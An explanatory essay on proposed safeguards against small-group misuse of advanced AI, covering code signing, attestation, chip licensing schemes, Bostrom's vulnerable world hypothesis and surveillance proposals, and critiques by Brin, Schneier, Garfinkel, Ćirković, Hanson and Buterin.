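# Signed-code hardware and AI inspection as safeguards against misuse of advanced AI

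## Small-group misuse, code signing and inspection: the basics

Signed-code hardware and AI inspection are two proposed safeguards against the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Signed-code hardware would consist of computer chips that run only programs that some authority has approved. AI inspection would use AI systems to examine other AI systems and how people use them, and to report or block dangerous systems and uses. Both safeguards are intended to prevent a few people from causing mass harm with AI, if AI makes that possible.

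A small group here means one person or a few people, without a state's resources, who want to cause mass harm. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI could lower the barriers to both. They judged that the models available then gave such attackers limited but growing help. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US officials temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism.

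### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose N people can carry out an attack, and each has a probability p of trying in a given year. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take a million capable people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each. On average one person a year tries, and the formula gives a chance of about 63% that at least one does. Both inputs are made up for illustration; nobody knows the true value of either. Now add a control that stops 99% of attempts. The chance that a given person both tries and gets through falls to one in a hundred million, and the yearly chance of a successful attempt falls to about 1%. (This counts every attempt that gets past the control as a success, which is pessimistic, since some attackers will simply be incompetent.)

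| Capable people | Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a success in one year | Chance of a success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99% | 9.5% | 63% |

A very good control therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it, and the delay gets shorter as the number of people capable of misuse grows. If better AI makes ten times as many people capable, a control that stops 99% of attempts leaves as much risk as one that stopped 90% did before the increase.

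The formula's result depends heavily on assuming that attempts are independent of one another and that failures of the control are too. People copy one another, so real attempts would probably come in clusters, with more quiet years and some very bad ones. The second assumption is a more serious problem. The formula gives each attempt a separate 1% chance of success, but if one person publishes a way around a lock, everyone who reads the instructions gets through, and last year's 99% figure no longer applies.

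### How a device checks a program

The hardware proposal relies on code signing, an old and ordinary technique. It starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the digest, and finding two different files with the same digest is computationally infeasible, according to the Secure Hash Standard of NIST, the US standards institute.

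Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer holds a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key, or signing key, secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a program, the signer computes its digest and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. A device that holds the public key can recompute the digest and check that the signature fits it. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature, so the scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

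To distribute an iPhone app, for example, a developer registers with Apple, which verifies the developer's real-world identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to its owner. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* states that all executable code on the device must be signed using an Apple-issued certificate. Apple also reviews apps before release, using both automated checks and human reviewers, and the phone checks signatures again as each piece of a running app loads into memory, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. If someone copies an unsigned program onto the phone, or alters one byte of a signed one, the check fails and the program does not run.

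The phone's operating system enforces the rule, so an attacker who replaced the operating system could drop the rule. Secure boot prevents this with a chain of signature checks that begins in the hardware. Each iPhone chip contains start-up code, including Apple's public key, in read-only memory that nobody can change after the chip is made. When the phone turns on, this code checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system, and the operating system checks the apps. If the bootloader or the system core fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode and the owner must connect it to a computer to restore it, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*.

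According to Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a valid signature establishes that nobody has modified the code and who controlled it when it was signed. How much assurance it gives that the code is harmless depends on how carefully the signer inspected it. They count the signing of malicious code among the main threats to code-signing systems, along with theft of the signing key.

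AI poses a further difficulty because the workload on a chip consists of a program, the inputs, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A signed program that accepts any file of weights will run any model, so a signing scheme for AI would need to cover the weights too. Nobody can sign users' questions in advance, so signing can control which model runs on a chip but not what someone does with an approved model. Inspection is meant to check that use.

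### Attestation and enclaves

Secure boot protects a device from altered software, but someone elsewhere cannot see whether the checks took place. Remote attestation gives them evidence in the form of a signed statement from a chip about the code it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, was published by the body that develops internet standards. It describes attestation as an exchange between an "attester", which produces the evidence, a "verifier", which compares the evidence with a policy, and a "relying party", which decides what to do with the result. During start-up, each layer of software adds to the evidence by measuring the next layer before handing over control, and tamper protection keeps a corrupted layer from rewriting its own record. In one example, a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key that decrypts it,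 only to a device that has passed attestation.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, define it by confidentiality, integrity (the hardware detects tampering) and attestation. They tested a server with eight B200s, recent AI chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer. Using an enclave reduced throughput by about 1–3% for running a model, when they configured the software well, and by 10–13% for training. This answers the objection that such protection would be far too slow, but they assumed the enclave was secure and did not test whether the protection holds.

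AI chips already contain much of the machinery needed for signed-code hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip. At start-up, the H100 checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. It also has a unique identity key, which Nvidia burns in during manufacture, and can produce signed attestation reports. But customers' own programs run without modification, and the chip does not check them. The proposals would add that check.

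They would also reverse the usual purpose of enclaves, which is to let a customer rent someone else's computer without exposing private data to its owner. An enclave would hide a harmful workload just as well, unless attestation shows an outsider which program is running inside.

### Why AI chips are a possible control point

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but an AI chip, a processor built for training and running large AI models, is a physical object that someone has to manufacture, ship and power, usually in a data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that computing power is measurable and that its supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% (one in 400,000) of all chips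 produced as of 2023. A rule that applied only to those chips could leave nearly all others unaffected.

Counting advanced AI chips looks feasible. In a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity said that fewer than two dozen factories could make them, and that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. A registry could record who owns each chip, much as governments do with cars.

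How much such a registry would catch depends on whether a model is being trained or run. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s for it and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Spreading the work over many sites would not yet do much to help a group evade the registry. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and even that run used proper AI chips. A small group will therefore be unable to train a frontier model, secretly or openly.

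Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) on four chips, and one with 397 billion on the eight chips of a single server. At the $40,000 that Astral Codex Ten gives for one H100, eight chips would cost $320,000. The test used B200s, a newer chip with a different price, but the cost is still on the order of a small company's budget. The gap between 100,000 chips and eight is probably the most important fact about hardware controls on small groups, because a rule that applies only to giant clusters governs who can create a dangerous model but not who can use an existing one.

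How much that matters depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a hosted model through its provider's servers and never hold the weights, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on whatever chips they can get. The provider can then no longer enforce its safeguards, and the remaining place to put a control is the chip itself.

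### Preventing a use and detecting it

Hardware can prevent unapproved uses of a chip by blocking unapproved programs, or help people detect them by recording what the chip ran. O'Gara and colleagues similarly divide hardware mechanisms into those that give outsiders visibility and those that enforce a rule. Location reporting gives visibility, while an offline licence, a signed permission without which the chip stops computing, enforces a rule. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also separates hardware that produces evidence for claims about AI from hardware that prevents violations.

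Detection can be enough when the harm is slow or the violator has something to lose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives detection and deterrence as purposes of verification because its subject is agreements between states, which can retaliate and expect to last. Training is also slow enough to allow a response. The Asterisk article calls for enforcement within weeks or months, which is quick enough to halt a training run midway. Neither condition holds reliably for a small group running a model. Its members may not care about punishment, and a model can produce what they want in an afternoon. There may still be time to respond if they then have to build or grow something, but an attack carried out entirely by computer might leave none.

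Detection also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account of a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, in which eight people died. Months earlier, monitoring at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had found the shooter's posts about gun violence, and the company had banned the account. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leadership decided against it, judging that the activity was not a credible or imminent plan.

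"Inspection" covers several activities that intrude on different people. In the most familiar kind, inspectors visit sites. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would require chip factories, AI chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips to register and submit to inspections. The inspectors would visit companies, not the owners of ordinary laptops.

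Inspection by software examines workloads instead. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has suggested that chips occasionally store snapshots of a training run. Once the most sensitive details had been concealed, a regulator could compare the snapshots with what the developer had declared. Cruder instruments could sit outside the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of traffic between chips, which would show how hard the chips were working and how they communicated, but not what they computed.

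An AI inspector is an AI system that examines another system's code, weights, behaviour or use and then reports or blocks what it finds. It could read far more than any staff of human reviewers, but what it can learn depends heavily on what it examines. A model can read a conversation as text, but another model's weights are billions of numbers, and the UN board considers current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems inadequate for verifying them reliably to other parties.

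People who take small-group misuse seriously hold four broad positions on which of these tools to use. Supporters of universal surveillance, an option the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored, would continuously monitor everyone's activity to stop attacks before they happen. Supporters of signed-code hardware would restrict what AI chips can run but would not otherwise monitor the chips' owners. Supporters of AI inspectors would have machines examine AI systems and their use, and show humans only what looks dangerous. Defenders of open computers would let people run what they like and focus on making society harder to attack.

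## The case for universal surveillance

The main argument for universal surveillance as a protection against small groups comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

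Bostrom's leading example is nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had banned nuclear research, the students it shut out would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, the police could have confiscated batteries and panes of glass, but not every fragment of glass, and the economy would still have needed metal. Some people would have used the weapon out of hatred, for extortion, or from curiosity.

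The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
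- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

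Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance matters most for the kind that small groups create.

| Bostrom's label | How devastation comes about | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, mainly states, gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
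| Type-2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | A much worse version of global warming |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Small groups can devastate civilisation if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

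### Why Bostrom turns to policing

In principle the world could protect itself by restricting technology, by changing people's motives, by extremely effective preventive policing, or by effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two offer only limited protection.

Stopping technological development would require ending invention nearly everywhere, which he would count as a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time but does not solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence. Censorship fails because others can rediscover the secret. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Controlling materials works well when they are scarce, like enriched uranium, but not when they are already everywhere, like glass.

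Bostrom's doubts about changing motives rest on arithmetic. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology; it might be one or many thousands. He suggests treating each order of magnitude (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) as about equally likely. If the possible answers span k orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the chance that there are enough of them by log₁₀(2)/k, or about 0.3/k. The reduction is 10 percentage points if k is three and 5 if k is six. This roughly matches his own estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove 5% or 10% of the risk.

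That leaves policing and global governance. To stop small groups, a state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Global governance would be needed because any state that refused would be a safe haven for attackers. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the world could not accept even one refusal, including from a state whose constitution protects privacy.

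This argument by elimination is strong when the dangerous ingredients are everywhere, but much weaker when they are not. Its strength for AI misuse therefore depends heavily on whether the necessary chips stay scarce, like enriched uranium, or become as common as glass.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design in which guards can watch any inmate without being seen. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation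 or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The design has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers. In another version, the system sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwards it to the authorities only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation.

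Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world economic output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is nearly $1.1 trillion a year. This was below 1% of output at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom does not break it down into equipment, computing and staff. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, if it worked as intended.

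He does not recommend building it. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he does not judge the overall balance. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because they are well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks them weak. He chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of the ways a government could use such a system. He suggests it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. But he maintains that such measures cover only some of the possible threats, and that a general ability to stop small groups may require fundamental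 change.

### What surveillance would catch

Restrictions on AI chips can affect only attacks that need those chips. A camera worn around the neck would also record laboratory work, cash purchases, and plans made in conversation or on paper. Encryption would not hide much, since the camera would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Bostrom mentions al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons decades ago. They did so without modern AI, so chip controls would not have affected either effort.

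Bostrom acknowledges, however, that surveillance would work only if preparations for an attack took long enough, were visible, and looked different from legitimate activity. Preparations for a biological attack may look legitimate, because someone developing a vaccine can use the same organisms and equipment as someone planning a release.

Even a very accurate system would also raise many false alarms, because plotters are so rare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and the system catches 99% of them in a year.

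| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged in a year | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 |

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To match that ratio, the software could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in ten thousand each year. Because it would monitor people continuously, that allows only one false flag in about 3.65 million days of wearing the tag.

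Not everyone the panopticon flagged would be imprisoned, though. Eight million false alarms a year is about 22,000 a day, and if each took an officer half an hour, about 1,400 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. For most of the people flagged, the harm would be an awkward call or an officer looking into their kitchen. So false alarms would not make the system unworkable, as long as officers could quickly recognize them. The vaccine researcher is a harder case, because the officer would see the same ambiguous scene that triggered the false alarm.

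Missed plotters are a more serious problem. A system that catches 99% of 8,000 plotters misses 80. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, those 80 could destroy 80 cities, and with the worst kind of pathogen, one plotter would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The operators could miss fewer plotters by flagging less suspicious behaviour, but false alarms would rise again.

### Letting citizens watch the watchers

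In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the science-fiction writer David Brin accepts that cameras will be everywhere and asks who should control them. He describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first, only the police see the images. In the second, any citizen can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and the camera control room. An officer arresting a shoplifter in the second city takes great care over the suspect's rights because she knows many people may be watching.

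Brin thinks laws against surveillance will fail because the powerful will have the cameras anyway, so citizens should demand the same ability to watch. He also argues that criticism is the only known remedy for error and that leaders hate to hear it. He thinks free societies work because they have found ways to hold powerful people accountable.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objects in *Privacy and Power* (2008) that mutual disclosure does not work between parties with unequal power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power. Schneier compares power to an exponent, because the more someone already has, the more they gain from the same new information. He favours cameras pointed at officials but opposes surveillance of everyone.

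Brin replied in a signed comment under Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008). He argued that watching the watchers, though imperfect, may give citizens enough power to keep elites careful, and said Schneier himself had cited an example. Brin presumably meant the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that he questioned Crespo. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

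The Crespo case supports both men's arguments, since Schneier also wants suspects to have such recordings. But it does not show that citizens could restrain a government that watched all of them all the time. Crespo's recording mattered because a court was willing to hear it, and a government that controlled the courts could ignore what its citizens saw.

Brin's open city would also be a poor defence against a small group planning mass murder. He keeps homes private, and someone might build a weapon in one. If any citizen could watch the control room, plotters could see where the police were looking. His evidence on crime is also less relevant than it seems. He reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed 60 cameras, crime in or near the watched zones fell to one seventieth of its earlier level, but he offers no comparison with similar towns that had no cameras. A thief who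 fears prison is also much easier to deter than someone ready to die.

### Letting software look first

Another way to reduce the intrusion is to limit what the watchers learn. In a conference talk, Ben Garfinkel (2018) gave the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Opening the bag would reveal everything else in it. Instead, a trained dog can sniff the bag, and the officer opens it only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns only about bombs. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about it.

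Garfinkel thinks software could do the same for data by screening it before any person sees it. Auditors can inspect the program, keep reliable logs of what it does and measure its error rate, which is hard to do for thousands of officers. Cryptography can sometimes make collecting the data unnecessary. Suppose police know that one person robbed three banks and want to find anyone whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records of tens of thousands of people and look for matches. Secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint answer without revealing their own data, can give the police only the names that appear in the records for all three locations. Garfinkel also describes a similar method, which he believes the Estonian government has used, for finding mismatches between companies' tax records.

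He adds that an agency could prove it was following an approved procedure without publishing the details. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This would weaken a common excuse for secrecy, that people who know the rules can get around them.

These methods work well when investigators can state exactly what they are looking for. A dog recognises particular chemicals, and the bank search has a precise answer. But nobody can currently specify the signs of a plot to cause mass harm. A search for people who bought a particular set of laboratory supplies might be feasible, but the panopticon's instruction to look for suspicious activity is far vaguer. Error rates would also be harder to establish than Garfinkel implies. Officers could count false alarms, but there have been too few real attempts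 at mass murder on this scale to measure how many the software would miss.

Privacy also depends on accuracy, as he points out. Automated screening would spare most people from being watched by a human, but because plots are so rare, almost everyone it did expose would be innocent.

### The risk of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to the panopticon is that a government could use it to stay in power forever. Bostrom accepts that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything they did was recorded might also become bland and cautious. If a world government fell into the wrong hands, he writes, political progress might end for good.

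He nevertheless argues against waiting until a threat is obvious. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. As a compromise, he proposes building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He concedes that this creates the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any use and by revealing only the information needed for a particular decision.

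Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, because it could pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. Even if it raised that risk, he thinks the protection against devastation might be worth it. The first argument is plausible, though he acknowledges in his notes that even a system that stayed uncorrupted might inspire others to build systems without democratic safeguards. The second depends on the probabilities of devastation and tyranny, which he doesn't estimate.

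Bostrom wants the system to suppress only what nearly everyone strongly opposes, but equipment that can stop any small group from building a bomb can also stop it from organising an opposition. The rules on its use would have to constrain even the people who operate it. At present, governments that want AI to analyse surveillance data may depend on private companies, which can refuse. According to the forum post *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, Anthropic declined to cross a "red line" on domestic bulk surveillance, which angered the US Department of War. A company's refusal is a fragile safeguard because a government could use another supplier or develop its own system.

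In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković adds that surveillance might create the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then produce more attackers, and so a reason for still more surveillance. He cites scholars of totalitarianism but does not measure the effect.

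Bostrom's arithmetic suggests this would matter less than it first appears. If halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 percentage points, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much. But that applies only to the chance of crossing the threshold for devastation. If each attacker kills a limited number of people, twice as many attackers would do roughly twice the harm.

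Ćirković also defends Bostrom against critics who accuse him of promoting totalitarianism, arguing that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for it only in proportion to the threat. This defence is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument about timing, because a government that builds the system before it knows what the threat is cannot make the system proportionate.

### Doubts about the premise

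Ćirković would rather study the urn itself, by mapping possible technologies and their connections so that researchers could recognise black balls early and leave them alone. He points out that a good mechanic can repair a car without monitoring all its parts, because the mechanic knows how they fit together. But a mechanic works on cars that already exist, and the most worrying inventions are those that nobody has thought of. A detailed map would also help attackers find dangerous technologies. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information.

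The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around extreme, unlikely events may work badly the rest of the time. O'Gara and colleagues judge that AI gives attackers limited but growing help, which is some evidence of the trend Hanson doubts but not the data series he asks for.

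The urn argument does not depend on a trend, because a single unexpected discovery would be enough. Bostrom can therefore hold that a long record of safety proves little. For the same reason, no amount of reassuring data could refute the hypothesis, which makes it a weak basis, on its own, for requiring everyone to wear a camera around their neck.

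## The case for chips that run only approved code

The plainest version of the signed-code proposal is a rule that "AI chips that cost $1k+ can only run signed code." It comes from a commenter, apparently Habryka (a name Nick Tarleton uses in the same thread), in an online discussion under a short post by Adam Scholl. Scholl wrote that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on a laptop. He expected that preventing this indefinitely would take controls much more costly or invasive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The commenter disagreed and said the signed-code rule would hardly change anyone's life.

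Habryka pointed out that iPhones and Android phones run only signed code, and that most gaming takes place on consoles with the same restriction. The comparison fits iPhones and consoles better than Android, which has long accepted apps that developers sign with keys they make themselves. Such a signature shows that an update comes from the original app's developer, but not that anyone approved it. Tarleton replied that no law requires these locks, and that people who want an unrestricted computer can easily buy one. He conceded that little would change in practice if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted.

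A threshold of $1,000 is very low. Plan A, the proposal for joint US and Chinese regulation, is mainly about chips like the H100, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no device costing less than $40,000 contains one. The best gaming graphics cards cost more than $1,000, so Habryka's rule would affect gamers, film studios and scientists as well as AI companies. It would also do more to limit misuse by small groups, since people already run downloaded models on such cards. But price is an awkward measure because chips get cheaper as they age and sellers could price them just below the threshold. A real rule would probably use speed and memory instead.

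Habryka was responding to a worry about training rather than misuse. He thinks making AI efficient enough to train on a laptop would take industrial levels of investment, and he is about 85% confident that preventing such investment would be enough. If individuals still came close to being able to cause enormous harm with consumer computers, he would use the remaining decades to build computers that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous code. The rule would have to work much sooner to stop a small group from misusing an existing model. Its effect would also depend on who signs the code, what they check before signing, and whether model weights count as code, none of which the thread specifies.

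### Signed firmware

More detailed designs start with signed firmware, because the firmware enforces the chip's other rules. Signatures alone don't stop an owner from reinstalling older firmware. If a manufacturer adds a restriction in version 5, for example, an owner could escape it by going back to version 4, which still has a genuine signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase and rejects anything older. Every signing scheme needs something similar, because a file's signature remains genuine even after its approval is withdrawn.

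### One licence from request to expiry

An offline licence limits how much a chip can compute before its owner needs new permission. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences as temporary passwords, each good for a set number of operations or memory transfers. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows. They suggest using licences for exports to countries where thieves or smugglers might divert the chips.

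Petrie worked out a minimal version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so at full load it performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations a week. A licence of that size would work as follows:

1. The owner reads the chip's device ID and sends it to the regulator, through a web portal or even by email. The regulator may also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
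2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a licence number (say 58) and the allowance of 6 × 10²⁰ operations. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file into the chip. Using the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, the chip checks the signature. It also checks that the device ID is its own, that 58 is higher than the number of any licence it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable.
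4. The chip permanently records the number 58, and only then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At full load it reaches zero after a week. The chip then halts and looks for licence 59, and if it finds none, it refuses to compute.

A licence is a file that anyone can copy, and the copy's signature is as valid as the original's. Each licence therefore carries a number, so that an owner can't run a chip forever by loading the same licence every week, and a device ID, so that an owner can't load one licence into thousands of chips. Because the numbers rise with each new licence, the chip has to store only the highest number it has used, not a list of every old licence.

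The chip's record of used licences has to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could restore an earlier state and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests eFuses, which are fuses inside the chip that it can blow but never repair. Space may be tight, because he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each weekly licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last a little under two years. Three-month licences would stretch them to 25 years, but a stolen chip could then keep working for up to three months. Chips without suitable memory could generate a random number at each start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. An old reply would not match the new number, so the chip would not need to keep a record, but its owner would have to contact the regulator much more often.

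Petrie's own design counts clock cycles instead of operations. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Counting cycles is less convenient for honest owners. If a chip averages 40% of its top speed, a licence for a week's worth of operations lasts two and a half weeks, while a licence for a week's worth of cycles still runs out after about a week. But cycles are easier to count, and Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off. Under his design, an owner who turns the chip off also loses whatever remains of the current licence.

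Licences of this kind would make stolen chips nearly worthless. They would also let a government stop a large training run by refusing to renew the licence, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a "controllable pause button". The paper proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set the quotas, so that training above a certain scale would need repeated approval.

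Weekly licences would do little to limit what a small group does with a finished model. Running a model on one eight-chip server for a week would take only eight licences, whereas training on 100,000 chips for 13 weeks would take 1.3 million, which a regulator could hardly fail to notice. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. At that rate, one licence would cover about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly a billion words, for a model with 229 billion parameters. Any quota large enough for ordinary business would therefore also let someone ask a few hundred dangerous questions.

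The regulator could still refuse licences to suspicious applicants, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips able to report their location could help keep advanced hardware away from terrorist groups. These measures would make it harder for a small group to own chips but would not affect a group that rents them, because the data-centre company would hold the licences and might never ask what its customer is doing.

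### Pausing every large chip at once

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has suggested using hardware controls without judging individual applicants. According to Coinlive, he proposed a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware that could cut available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. This was the second of his two strategies; the first was legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI.

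Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, is wary of detailed regulation because it goes out of date. He notes that a Californian bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained an advanced model for about $6 million. Costs were also shifting from training models to running them. The same criticism applies to licences based on the size of a training run. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

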